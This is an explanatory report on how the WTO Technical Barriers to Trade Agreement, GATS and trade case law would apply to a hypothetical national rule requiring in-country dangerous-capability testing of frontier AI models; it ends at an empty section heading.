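# World Trade Organization rules on product testing and what they mean for AI safety tests

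## The WTO, the TBT Agreement and how products are tested

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the body in which governments agree on rules for trade and settle disputes about them. It began work in Geneva on 1 January 1995. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), the WTO Secretariat's report on AI and trade, puts the number of members at 166. A Member (the treaties use the capital letter) is a government or a customs territory such as Hong Kong. Only Members can bring cases, so a company that objects to a foreign rule has to persuade its own government to bring one.

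The best-known WTO rules limit tariffs, the taxes that countries charge on imports. Others, including those in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), deal with obstacles that remain even when tariffs are low or zero. The TBT Agreement governs how WTO Members regulate products and check that products comply. A technical barrier is a product rule or test that makes importing harder, intentionally or not.

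### Why a test can cost more than a tariff

Suppose a country charges no tariff on electric kettles but requires its own safety test, which costs $10,000 for each model. A foreign maker that ships 1,000 kettles at $25 each pays $10 per kettle for the test, equivalent to a 40% tariff. A maker that ships 100,000 pays ten cents per kettle, or 0.4%. The fixed fee therefore burdens small exporters and firms trying out a new market most. *Trading with Intelligence* similarly warns that micro, small and medium-sized firms in particular stand to lose trade opportunities if countries' AI rules fragment.

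If ten countries each require their own test, the maker pays for ten tests that may all show the same thing, and may have to wait for each one. If the product requirements also differ, the maker has to redesign the kettle and loses the savings of making one model for everybody.

Some differences in product requirements have good reasons. European sockets supply about 230 volts and North American ones about 120, so the two markets cannot have identical kettles. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), a chapter on how the TBT Agreement applies to connected and automated products, criticizes differences that are "unnecessary and ill founded", which hurt consumers and industry as well as trade.

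WTO Members can raise complaints about each other's measures, known as specific trade concerns, in the TBT Committee, outside formal litigation. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023) cites a preliminary study by the WTO Secretariat, which found that complaints about cybersecurity rules involved an average of $159 billion of imports each. This figure measures the trade exposed to the rule. The trade lost because of the rule would be much smaller.

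### From the Standards Code to the TBT Agreement

The WTO's predecessor was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, whose parties cut tariffs in successive long negotiating rounds. As tariffs fell, product rules mattered more. The Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979, produced the first agreement on technical barriers, usually called the Standards Code. The Code was plurilateral, meaning that it bound only the governments that signed it. There were 32 signatories, according to *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a training module from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

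The next round produced the WTO and the TBT Agreement, which has been in force since 1 January 1995. According to the WTO's *The TBT agreement* (2014), the new text "strengthened and clarified" the Code. The largest change was that the agreement binds every WTO member, because governments must accept it as part of the package when they join.

The wording also changed between the 1979 Code and the 1995 Agreement. The Code's preamble, reproduced in the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, refers to "methods for certifying conformity", while the 1995 text refers to "procedures for assessment of conformity". Certification is only one way to check a product. The older Code also dealt with testing, but the newer phrase puts laboratory tests, factory inspections, certificates and official approvals under one heading and one set of duties. The 1995 definitions also cover production methods related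 to a product, whereas the Code concentrated on the product's own characteristics.

Finally, the WTO made enforcement harder to escape. Governments could no longer block rulings against them, as they could under GATT. However, the WTO's appeals tribunal, the Appellate Body, has had no members since late 2020.

The Agreement has two competing purposes. According to UNCTAD's summary, it aims to keep Members' product rules and checks from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade, while leaving Members enough discretion to protect health, national security, the environment, consumers and other interests. Nearly every argument about a testing rule is over whether the obstacle it creates is unnecessary.

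### The vocabulary, on one kettle

A **technical regulation** is a mandatory document that lays down product characteristics or related production methods. One example is a law that bans shops from selling kettles that don't switch themselves off when they boil dry.

The International Electrotechnical Commission, in which national committees draft electrical standards together, publishes a much more detailed specification for appliances that heat liquids, IEC 60335-2-15. This is a **standard**, a document in which a recognized body sets out rules or characteristics for products, and compliance with it is voluntary. A standard differs from a technical regulation in legal force, not content. If the parliament rewrites its law so that every kettle must meet IEC 60335-2-15, the requirement becomes a technical regulation, although engineers will still call the document a standard.

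Somebody then has to check whether a given kettle complies. Any procedure for checking this is called a **conformity assessment procedure**, and the laboratory, inspector or certifier that carries it out is a conformity assessment body. A laboratory might let the kettle boil dry, time the cut-off and measure how hot the handle gets. An inspector might visit the factory to see whether the kettles coming off the line match the sample the laboratory tested. A certifier reads the reports and issues a certificate.

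Governments can also accept a **supplier's declaration of conformity**, the maker's own statement that its product meets the requirements, instead of requiring outside certification. The EU does this for kettles, and officials then check products already on sale. Whether a government accepts a declaration or requires an outside test often matters more to an exporter than the wording of the safety requirement.

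A regulator has two reasons to believe a laboratory's report. The first is **accreditation**, a formal finding by an authoritative body that a conformity assessment body is competent. Assessors visit the laboratory, watch staff at work and compare its methods with ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The second is calibration. The laboratory checks its thermometer against a more accurate one, which was checked against a more accurate one in turn, in a chain that ends at a national measurement institute. A reading of 85 °C on a handle in Shenzhen therefore means the same as it would in Stuttgart, within a margin that both laboratories can state.

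This makes it reasonable to accept foreign test results. Governments sometimes sign a treaty, called a **mutual recognition agreement**, to accept conformity assessments done in each other's territory. **Equivalence** goes further because it applies to the regulations themselves. A Member accepts another Member's different regulation because it achieves the same objective. For example, two countries might require different cut-off designs to protect people from overheated kettles.

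### The main duties

Articles 2 and 3 of the Agreement cover technical regulations, Article 4 covers voluntary standards, and Articles 5 to 9 cover conformity assessment. Later articles deal with information, developing countries, the TBT Committee and disputes. Annex 1 contains the definitions, and Annex 3 is a code of good practice for bodies that write standards. Many of the duties appear twice, once for the rules and once for the procedures used to check that products meet them.

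| Duty | Technical regulations | Conformity assessment procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Treat imports no less favourably than like domestic products or like products from elsewhere | Art. 2.1 | Art. 5.1.1 |
| Create no unnecessary obstacles to trade | Art. 2.2 | Art. 5.1.2 |
| Use relevant international standards or guides as a basis, with exceptions | Art. 2.4 | Art. 5.4 |
| Consider accepting foreign rules as equivalent; accept foreign results whenever possible, on conditions | Art. 2.7 | Art. 6.1 |
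| Notify certain drafts to other Members and take their comments into account | Art. 2.9 | Art. 5.6 |
| Leave a reasonable interval before the measure takes effect, except in urgent cases | Art. 2.12 | Art. 5.9 |
| Run an enquiry point that answers other Members' questions | Art. 10.1 | Art. 10.1 |

### What AI safety tests are and who runs them

An AI safety test is meant to find out what harm a model could do or help someone do, and how well its safeguards hold. The most relevant kind here is the **dangerous-capability evaluation**, which checks whether a model can cause serious harm or help someone cause it, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Testers may ask the model expert-level questions or have it try to break into a practice computer network cut off from the internet. They may also give two groups of novices the same laboratory task, let only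 one group use the model, and compare how far each group gets.

Developers run most of these tests themselves, before release and under their own safety policies. State institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, run some and have worked largely through agreements with developers. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research run others, on terms they negotiate with each company. Public testing capacity can be limited. For example, the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

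Much of what supports the kettle test is missing or immature for AI safety tests. Laboratories have no unit of dangerous capability to calibrate against. A model's score can change with the wording of the prompt, the software tools it may use and the computing time the testers allow, so a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. There is also no settled way to accredit evaluators for this work. A government therefore has more reason to distrust a foreign AI evaluation than a foreign thermometer, but a government that merely wants to favour its own laboratories can give the same reasons.

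Giving testers access can also be difficult. A kettle maker can post a sample to a laboratory without risk. Some AI tests use the same interface as customers, but deeper ones may need the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, is the nearest existing thing to a product-safety law for AI, and it applies in stages. It covers providers outside the EU as well as inside, under Article 2 as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can be used in many different applications, have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market by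 then into compliance, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used in fields such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that the EU already regulates. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the change to delays in both the technical standards and the national authorities that were to supervise the system.

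The Act requires conformity assessment, much like that for products such as kettles, for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models as such. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider has to assess it against the Act's requirements, in some cases through an outside body that a national authority has designated for that type of AI. A provider that follows a **harmonised standard**, a European standard requested by the European Commission, is presumed to comply.

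Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The most capable models are those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. Their providers must evaluate them and try to provoke bad behaviour in them, but no outside laboratory has to certify the models first. Providers may rely on a code of practice, though a recital of the amending law states that such codes give no presumption of conformity. The Commission supervises providers through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first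 requests for information*.

### Country A's rule

Suppose a hypothetical WTO Member, Country A, goes further. It requires every AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations to pass a dangerous-capability evaluation in a laboratory in its territory. The test takes 90 days, costs $2 million and requires access to the model's weights. Country A ignores results from abroad, whoever produced them. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication.

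An operation here is one addition or multiplication during training. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months. The rule therefore covers only models from organisations with a great deal of computing power. The threshold is ten times the EU's, and California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 10^26.

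The fee is rarely the main problem for those organisations. The test would take 0.2% of sales for a developer that expects to sell $1 billion in A, though a developer that expects only $10 million would spend 20% and might decide not to sell there. The 90-day wait may be a bigger problem, since developers often replace their models within months. If nine other countries copied the rule, a developer could either do the tests one after another and wait 900 days, or do them all at once and give its weights to ten laboratories.

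Different features of A's rule raise issues under different parts of the Agreement. The 10^26 threshold determines whose models must be tested, which matters for discrimination. The 90 days, the fee and the demand for weights are relevant to whether the test is stricter than necessary. A's refusal to consider foreign results must be judged under Article 6, and the 30 days leave other governments and developers very little time to react. Whether A's choice of test is allowed also depends on whether there is an international standard it should have used. But the Agreement applies to "products", and A's lawyers could first argue that a model customers use over the internet is not one.

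## Deciding whether the Agreement covers a testing rule

If A's lawyers win that argument, the TBT Agreement does not apply. This would help A, because the Agreement is generally harder for regulators to comply with than GATT. As Trachtman notes in *WTO Seal Products Case*, the Agreement adds tests of necessity and lacks GATT's list of general exceptions. A rule outside the Agreement still has to satisfy GATT if it affects goods, and a separate treaty covers services. But a government complaining about a slow or duplicated test would lose its most useful arguments.

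A can argue that its rule falls outside the Agreement, either because the rule isn't the kind of document the Agreement regulates or because a model isn't a product. WTO tribunals have dealt at length with which kinds of document the Agreement regulates, but have hardly considered digital products.

### The three-part test

From 1997 France banned asbestos and products containing it, and Canada, a major exporter of the mineral, challenged the ban. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001) the Appellate Body broke the definition of a technical regulation into parts, and it used the same test a year later in *EC–Sardines*. A document is a technical regulation if

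1. it applies to an identifiable product or group of products;
2. it lays down at least one characteristic of the product, or a production method related to those characteristics; and
3. compliance is mandatory.

A document that fails any of these falls outside the definition, as the WTO panel in *EU–Palm Oil (Malaysia)* confirmed in 2024.

A rule doesn't have to name its product. The French decree covered thousands of articles because they contained asbestos. The Appellate Body required products to be identifiable because nobody can enforce a rule without knowing what it applies to. A's rule identifies models by the computation used to train them. Inspectors can't work out that amount from a finished model, because they can count the parameters in its file but can't tell how much data the developer used. A would have to rely on the developer's records, which makes enforcement harder, but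 the group of models is still identifiable.

The Appellate Body read "characteristics" broadly, to include a product's composition, size, colour, flammability and viscosity, as well as its appearance and labelling. Flammability is the closest comparison for AI because it describes how a product behaves under set conditions. Whether an AI model gives a novice significant help in making a biological weapon is also a question of behaviour under set conditions, although testers can measure it far less exactly than flammability.

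But the rule must set a requirement for the product. A's rule does, because a model must pass. If A only told developers to run an evaluation and send in the results, the rule would impose a duty on the company but set no requirement for the model. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models are closer to this kind of rule. Besides evaluating the model, providers must mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as Sekine (2024) explains in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*. The Act's rules for high-risk systems look more like product rules. For example, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.

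The Agreement's rules on conformity assessment also might not cover a test with no pass mark and no standard behind it, because they apply to checks against a technical regulation or a standard. That would be perverse, since a vague testing rule would face less scrutiny than a clear one. A complainant's best reply would be that if A keeps some models off the market because of their test results, it is applying a limit, whether or not it has published one.

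A rule can be "mandatory" even if products that don't meet it can still be sold. In *EC–Sardines*, Peru objected to an EU rule that reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*. Peruvian exporters could still sell their own species under another name. In *US–Tuna II (Mexico)* (2012), Mexican firms could sell tuna in the United States without a "dolphin-safe" label, but anyone making a dolphin-safety claim had to meet the US definition. Both measures counted as technical regulations because each set the only conditions for using a valuable description.

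The palm oil panel went further, concluding that binding conditions for entering a segment of the market are enough to make a measure a technical regulation. EU law let member states count biofuels made from food and feed crops towards their renewable energy targets only up to a limit of at most 7%. Companies could legally sell as much of this fuel as they liked, but the panel found little or no demand for fuel that didn't count. On this reasoning, a rule that barred hospitals and banks from using untested AI models would probably be a technical regulation even if the models remained on general sale.

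### Production methods that leave no trace

The definition also covers production methods if they are "related" to the product's characteristics. Pasteurization clearly qualifies because heating milk changes what is in it. Other methods make no physical difference to the product. A plank from an illegally felled tree can be identical to one from a legally felled tree, and lawyers have argued since the 1990s about whether the Agreement covers rules that distinguish between them.

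The Appellate Body could have settled this in *EC–Seal Products* (2014). Canada and Norway had challenged an EU ban on seal products that made exceptions, mainly for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and for hunts that manage marine resources. The panel treated the type of hunter and hunt as characteristics of the final product. *Measures with Multiple Purposes*, a commentary on the case, objects that any fact about production, such as the seal having been killed by an Inuit hunter, would then be a product characteristic, and the definition's separate mention of production methods would be pointless.

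The WTO's Appellate Body reversed the panel. It found no basis for treating the hunter's identity, or the type or purpose of the hunt, as a product characteristic. It also said the measure had to be judged as a whole. The French decree had banned products containing asbestos because the fibres cause cancer, and its exceptions were narrow and temporary. The EU's seal rules mainly set conditions about who had hunted the animal and why, so the ban on products containing seal was not their main feature.

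That left open whether the hunting conditions were related production methods. The Appellate Body said that a method must have "a sufficient nexus" to a product's characteristics, but according to the WTO's summary of the case (2021), it could not complete the analysis, so it never applied the phrase to the hunts. The EU still lost under GATT because of how it had designed and applied the exception for indigenous hunts.

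The ruling also left open whether the EU's measure would have been a technical regulation if it had banned all seal products, a question that the blog post *The EU Seal Products Measure Is Not a Technical Regulation (2014)* raised at the time. The Appellate Body's reasoning suggests that a ban on pure seal products prescribes no characteristic, whereas a ban on other products that contain seal might. A country that banned a whole class of AI models could likewise argue that it had prescribed no characteristic for them.

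In the palm oil case, the EU relied on the same distinction. It said its rules dealt with the environmental effects of growing the crop, especially indirect land-use change, which happens when fuel crops displace food farming into forests and other carbon-rich land. The panel agreed that the criteria for measuring this risk were not product characteristics. But the rules used those criteria to classify whole crops, and the panel held that being made from a particular crop is a characteristic, much like being made from a particular species of sardine. The characteristic was therefore the raw material, and counting as renewable energy was the advantage that depended on it. Having decided this, the panel did not rule on the question of related production methods, just as the Appellate Body had not.

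A panel in a parallel case brought by Indonesia also found the 7% limit to be a technical regulation, according to Indonesia at Melbourne, a university blog. The EU won on much of the substance but objected to this finding. It told other Members that the approach was "unduly broad" and might cover more measures than governments had intended (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2025*, 2025). There is no Appellate Body to settle the point, so a future panel could follow this approach or reject it.

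For AI, the nearest thing to a raw material is training data. If A required developers to remove papers on enhancing viruses from the data, this would be a product characteristic under the palm oil reasoning. Even without that reasoning, there is a good case that the rule is covered, since its purpose is to change what information the model can provide. A requirement to train models using renewable electricity would not change how the model behaves, so it resembles the rule about who killed the seal.

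It probably doesn't matter that A's threshold of 10^26 operations also concerns how a model is produced. More training computation tends to produce a more capable model, so production and capability are connected. And A uses the threshold only to choose which models to test, while whether a model may be sold depends on what it can do.

### Is a model a good or a service?

The TBT Agreement covers products but not services, and it doesn't define the boundary between them. Four ways of supplying the same model show where the two are hard to distinguish.

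Suppose a company first ships the model inside a warehouse robot. The robot is a good, and Sekine considers it uncontroversial that GATT applies to such machines. A rule about how the robot's software must behave is a rule about the robot, just as a rule about a kettle's cut-off switch is a rule about the kettle.

Now suppose the company sells the weights on a drive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Customs officers treat recorded media, such as software on disks and music on CDs, as goods. Few developers would sell a model this way, but the example shows that whether the Agreement covers a testing rule can depend on how the model is delivered.

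If the customer downloads the same terabyte, nothing physical crosses the border, but the customer still gets the same file and can keep it and run it without the seller. This is a good reason to apply the same rules as for the drive, since otherwise a government could change its trade obligations by changing the method of delivery. The opposing argument is that GATT was written for physical objects and that delivering content by wire is a service. According to Sekine, the EU has long taken this side, even for content that could also come on a disk. The United States has at times leaned towards GATT, which opens markets more fully. Members have discussed the question since 1998 without agreeing, and no panel has decided whether a downloaded file can itself be a good.

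Most customers of the leading developers never receive the weights. They send a prompt to a data centre, perhaps in another country, and get an answer back. They own nothing afterwards and lose access when the subscription ends. This looks like a service, and Sekine finds it natural to treat it as one. A's demand that developers hand over their weights for testing doesn't change this, because the laboratory isn't buying the model and customers still receive only answers.

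#### Rules that affect both

A single law can regulate all four, and Members can challenge it under more than one treaty. The leading case is *Canada–Periodicals* (1997). To protect its own magazines, Canada banned imports of "split-run" editions, in which a foreign publisher reuses its articles but sells the advertising space to Canadian firms. *Sports Illustrated* avoided the ban by sending its pages electronically to a printer in Ontario. Canada then put an 80% tax on the advertising in split-run editions.

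When the United States complained under GATT, Canada replied that the tax dealt with advertising services, a sector it had never agreed to open. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because the articles and advertisements, though they had features of services, together made up a physical product, the magazine. It found that obligations on goods and services could exist side by side, and that Canada's freedom under the services treaty didn't remove its duties under GATT.

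This helps anyone challenging A's rule as it applies to robots and drives, including robots that run part of their model on a remote server. It doesn't settle whether the Agreement covers downloads, because the Appellate Body was ruling on the printed magazine, even though the pages of *Sports Illustrated* crossed the border as data.

If nearly all trade in powerful models takes place online, A could cite *Seal Products* to argue that its measure, judged as a whole, regulates services and affects goods only incidentally. This argument has two weaknesses. First, everyone in *Seal Products* agreed that the seal products were goods, and the dispute was over whether the measure laid down their characteristics. Second, *Canada–Periodicals* dealt directly with a measure that affected both goods and services, and the Appellate Body applied the rules on goods.

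#### Where the EU and the academics stand

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in 2021, and China later raised a specific trade concern about the Act there. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) also treats the TBT Agreement as relevant. It finds that the Act's bans on certain AI systems could conflict with both the Agreement and the services treaty (GATS).

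The notification is limited evidence that the Agreement covers AI delivered digitally, because governments often notify as a precaution. Notifying takes little effort, and failing to notify can break the rules. The EU also had an obvious reason to notify the Act, which covers AI in physical goods such as machinery, toys and medical devices. The notification is therefore consistent with the EU's older view that digital deliveries are services. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, notes that several governments have notified AI measures, but lists whether AI fits the TBT framework as an unresolved challenge.

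*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, takes the opposite view. It calls classifying generative AI as goods in general legally and strategically untenable, and analyses national AI rules as regulation of services instead. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, the South Korean trade official 고 (2026) points out that the Agreement's drafters had static, tangible goods in mind, whereas AI systems change and mix goods with services. This mismatch would remain even if AI counted as a product.

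These positions conflict less than they appear to. AI can't be labelled "goods" in general, because most generative AI reaches customers as a service, but a robot with a language model in it can still be a good. Sekine's assumption that both sets of rules can apply, depending on how the AI reaches the customer, fits *Canada–Periodicals* best.

### If the model is a service

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) took effect on the same day as the TBT Agreement, but its duties vary much more from one government to another. Some duties, such as not favouring one foreign country's suppliers over another's, apply to nearly all services. The strongest apply only in sectors that a Member has listed in its schedule of commitments, and each Member may attach conditions to its entries.

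So the first thing to check is A's schedule. Governments wrote most schedules in the 1990s, and none has a line for AI models. A hosted model could fall under computer services, perhaps as data processing, and many Members have made commitments in that sector. Older wording may still cover AI. In *China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the Appellate Body read China's commitment on distributing sound recordings as covering music sent over the internet. But if A has committed nothing in the relevant sector, a complainant can claim little more than that A discriminated between foreign countries or breached some duties to publish rules.

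Where A has made a commitment, Article XVI bars it from restricting market access in certain ways unless its schedule allows them. Sekine argues that the AI Act may breach this article if it keeps some AI services out of the EU. *US–Gambling* (2005) gives the argument some support, because the Appellate Body treated a ban on online betting as a quota of zero. But A's test doesn't limit the number of suppliers, since any developer may enter with a model that passes. This makes the test look more like a quality requirement under Article VI.

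Article VI, on domestic regulation, requires Members to administer general measures reasonably, objectively and impartially in committed sectors. Article VI:5 adds limits on licensing requirements, qualification requirements and technical standards. Sekine thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would count as technical standards, because negotiators have used a definition that covers both a service's characteristics and how a firm supplies it.

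To win under Article VI:5, a complainant must show that the requirement undermines a commitment and fails one of the treaty's criteria, for instance by being more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. The complainant must also show that nobody could reasonably have expected the requirement when A made its commitment. This should be easy, since no negotiator in 1994 expected a biological-weapons test for a computer service.

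A would have difficulty justifying a dangerous-capability evaluation on the basis of "quality of the service", because the evaluation protects the public from customers who misuse the model, and those customers may be satisfied with its quality. A would probably have to rely on the exceptions in Article XIV, which cover public order, human life and health, and safety. Sekine considers the requirement that a measure be "necessary" the biggest obstacle to using them, but concludes that the AI Act can be consistent with WTO rules.

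Article VI also required Members to negotiate fuller rules on domestic regulation. The WTO adopted a set for accountancy in 1998. About 70 Members agreed on broader rules for services in 2021, but left out a general necessity test. So the services rules on testing remain much less extensive than Articles 5 to 9 of the TBT Agreement.

The two agreements differ most on foreign test results. Under the TBT Agreement, Members must accept them whenever possible, subject to conditions. Under Article VII of GATS, a Member "may" recognize licences, certificates or requirements met abroad. Only a Member that does so for one country must give others an adequate chance to negotiate a similar arrangement or to show that their own requirements deserve recognition. Article VII also concerns the approval of service suppliers, such as foreign accountants, and may not cover tests of the model itself. A's refusal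 to consider any foreign evaluation would therefore be much easier to defend if models are services.

### Government purchasing and voluntary codes

A might apply its test only to models that its own ministries buy. Under Article 1.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, specifications that government bodies write for their own needs fall outside the Agreement. The Agreement on Government Procurement covers them instead, but binds only the Members that have joined it, and only for the purchases they have listed. Its parties accept a similar duty not to use specifications or tests to create unnecessary obstacles to trade. If A required its suppliers to have every model tested, including those they sell only to private customers, it would be regulating the market and the exclusion would no longer apply.

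Voluntary codes raise the question of what counts as "mandatory". The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Providers can choose whether to sign it, and Meta refused. Sekine explains that following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does.

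This makes the code different from the US dolphin-safe rules, which allowed no other way to claim that tuna was dolphin-safe. As long as the EU's AI Office actually accepts other evidence, the code is not a technical regulation. If the office began rejecting all other evidence, a complainant could use the tuna and palm oil rulings to argue that the code had become binding in practice.

The code might still be a "standard" under the Agreement, which would bring less strict duties, including not to discriminate or create unnecessary obstacles. To qualify, a "recognized body" must have approved it for common and repeated use. The European Commission has endorsed the code, but it is unsettled whether the Commission counts as a recognized body when it does so. The code would also have to deal with products, which again raises the question of whether hosted models are products. Agreements under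 which developers let state institutes test their models are even further from being technical regulations than the code is, because a developer can decline.

### The verdict for Country A

A's rule passes the three-part test because it applies to an identifiable group of models, limits the capabilities they may have, and keeps untested ones off the market. The laboratory evaluation is the procedure for checking that limit. The TBT Agreement therefore covers the rule when a model arrives inside a machine or on a drive, even though most of A's imports come over the internet.

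A panel would more likely apply GATS to models that customers can only use online, and A's legal risk would then depend on its GATS commitments. A panel could treat downloaded weights as either a good or a service. A government challenging the rule would bring claims under both the Agreement and GATS, and would point to an affected product that is clearly a good, such as a robot.

A could rewrite the rule to cover only hosted models, which would make the TBT claims weak. But A would then test the models that developers can still fix or withdraw, while exempting the ones that customers can copy and keep.

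## Finding out whether a relevant international standard exists

If A leaves its rule as it is, the Agreement applies to at least some of the models, and A's officials have to find out whether an international standard for dangerous-capability evaluations exists. If one does, Article 2.4 requires A to use it as a basis for its regulation, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for A's purpose. Article 5.4 creates a similar duty for the testing procedure, but refers to "guides or recommendations" instead of standards.

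The officials can't simply look up whether a relevant international standard exists, because the TBT Agreement doesn't list the organizations whose standards count. The WTO's separate agreement on food safety and animal and plant health does identify such organizations, including the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food. In *US–Tuna II*, the WTO Appellate Body took the lack of a list in the TBT Agreement as a sign that the Agreement also aims to encourage standards from bodies that were not yet setting any when it was adopted.

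Governments therefore argue about which documents qualify. A complainant will point to a standard that the regulator ignored. A regulator may point to one that it followed, because under Article 2.5 a regulation that pursues an objective such as safety and follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. *Tuna* (2012), a post on a blog about international economic law, calls these two effects of a standard "offensive and defensive".

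### Building a definition from Annex 1

Annex 1 of the Agreement doesn't define "international standard", so the Appellate Body built a definition from three others. Annex 1.2 defines a standard as a document that a recognized body has approved, that is meant for repeated use, and that deals with products or how they are made. Annex 1.4 defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO Members. The third definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a 1991 glossary that applies wherever Annex 1 doesn't depart from it. The Guide defines a standardizing body as one with "recognized activities in standardization".

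An international standard is a standard approved by a body that has recognized activities in standardization and is open to all WTO Members. Whether a standard counts as international depends mainly on who approved it. Even an evaluation method used by laboratories all over the world wouldn't qualify if it had been approved only by a body that wasn't open to all Members.

Apart from openness, the conditions are fairly easy to meet. The body doesn't need its own constitution or administration, standard-setting doesn't have to be its main function, and a single standard can be enough. Other governments must at least know, or have reason to expect, that the body sets standards. Recognition is easier to show when more countries take part. But recognition by the participants isn't necessarily enough, because the resulting duties bind every WTO Member, including those that did not take part.

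### The tuna case and the closed door

Mexico argued that the United States should have based its dolphin-safe label on the definition used under the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP). Crowley and Howse, in *Tuna–Dolphin II*, describe the AIDCP as a regional intergovernmental regime. In the eastern tropical Pacific, some boats catch tuna by encircling the dolphins that swim above them. The AIDCP allowed the label for tuna caught this way if observers saw no dolphins killed or seriously injured, but the US rules did not.

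The panel considered the AIDCP international because its parties could invite any country to join. The Appellate Body disagreed because the parties had to agree on each invitation by consensus, so any one of them could block it. Mexico called the invitation a formality and noted that no other country had asked to join. The Appellate Body replied that an invitation is a formality only if it follows automatically once a Member expresses interest, and that Mexico had not shown this.

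The United States also objected to the AIDCP's membership rules. Countries whose boats fished in the area could sign the agreement, but countries that only wanted to protect dolphins or inform consumers could not. The Appellate Body agreed that an international standardizing body must not privilege particular interests. This matters for AI because only a few countries have companies that train the most powerful models. A body open only to those countries would include the home country of nearly every developer but exclude governments whose only interest is protecting their people from the models.

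The United States would have won on Article 2.4 anyway, because the panel had found that Mexico failed to show the AIDCP standard would meet the US objectives, and that result stood.

### The Six Principles

The Appellate Body interpreted "open" using the Six Principles, a decision that the TBT Committee adopted in 2000. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, call it arguably the Committee's most important decision in more than 20 years. They studied 260 regional trade agreements to see how far negotiators had adopted the principles in them. Locks points out that the G7's trade ministers have also called for information and communication technology standards to comply with the principles.

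| Principle | What a standardizing body should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Make its work programme and proposals accessible, and leave enough time for comments |
| Openness | Let bodies from all WTO Members take part at every stage |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region, and have procedures that seek consensus |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory needs, markets and new science without harming competition or innovation; set performance requirements rather than designs where possible |
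| Coherence | Avoid duplicating the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries take part, and take their constraints into account |

Transparency would be difficult for a dangerous-capability evaluation. If a standardizing body published its test questions about pathogens, attackers could learn from them and developers could train models on the answers, which would make the test useless. The body could publish the method and keep the questions secret, but other governments would then have to trust a part of the standard that they couldn't examine. The definition in ISO/IEC Guide 2 also requires an international standard to be available to the public. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the TBT Agreement requires this too.

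An international standard for AI safety tests can be ineffective because it takes too long to write. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years, by which time developers will have replaced the models it was written for. If it listed particular questions, they could be too easy by the time it came out. A standard that described how to choose questions, how hard to push the model and how to report the result would last longer, but laboratories following it could more easily reach different results.

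Few poorer countries have people who can evaluate frontier models. The shortage of expertise extends beyond AI. At the TBT Committee's 100th meeting, in November 2026, a session on writing standards discussed how limited resources and technical expertise hold developing countries back, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

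#### What legal force the principles have

The panel in *EC–Sardines* treated the 2000 decision as a mere statement of policy preference. In *US–Tuna II*, the Appellate Body gave it more weight. All WTO Members sit on the TBT Committee, and they adopted the decision by consensus after the TBT Agreement was concluded. The decision can therefore count as a "subsequent agreement" under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which tribunals take into account when they interpret the TBT Agreement.

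The decision bore directly on two terms in the definition, "open" and "recognized". It clarified that a body must be open on a non-discriminatory basis throughout the development of a standard. Entry rules that disadvantage some Members in practice count against the body, even if they look neutral on paper. A body that follows the principles can more easily show that its activities are "recognized".

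Japan argued for a stricter rule, under which no standard would qualify if the body that developed it had disregarded the principles. The Appellate Body made openness a condition but treated compliance with the principles as evidence of recognition. A standards body that did little for developing countries would have a weaker claim to recognition, but wouldn't automatically be ruled out.

### Does a standard need consensus?

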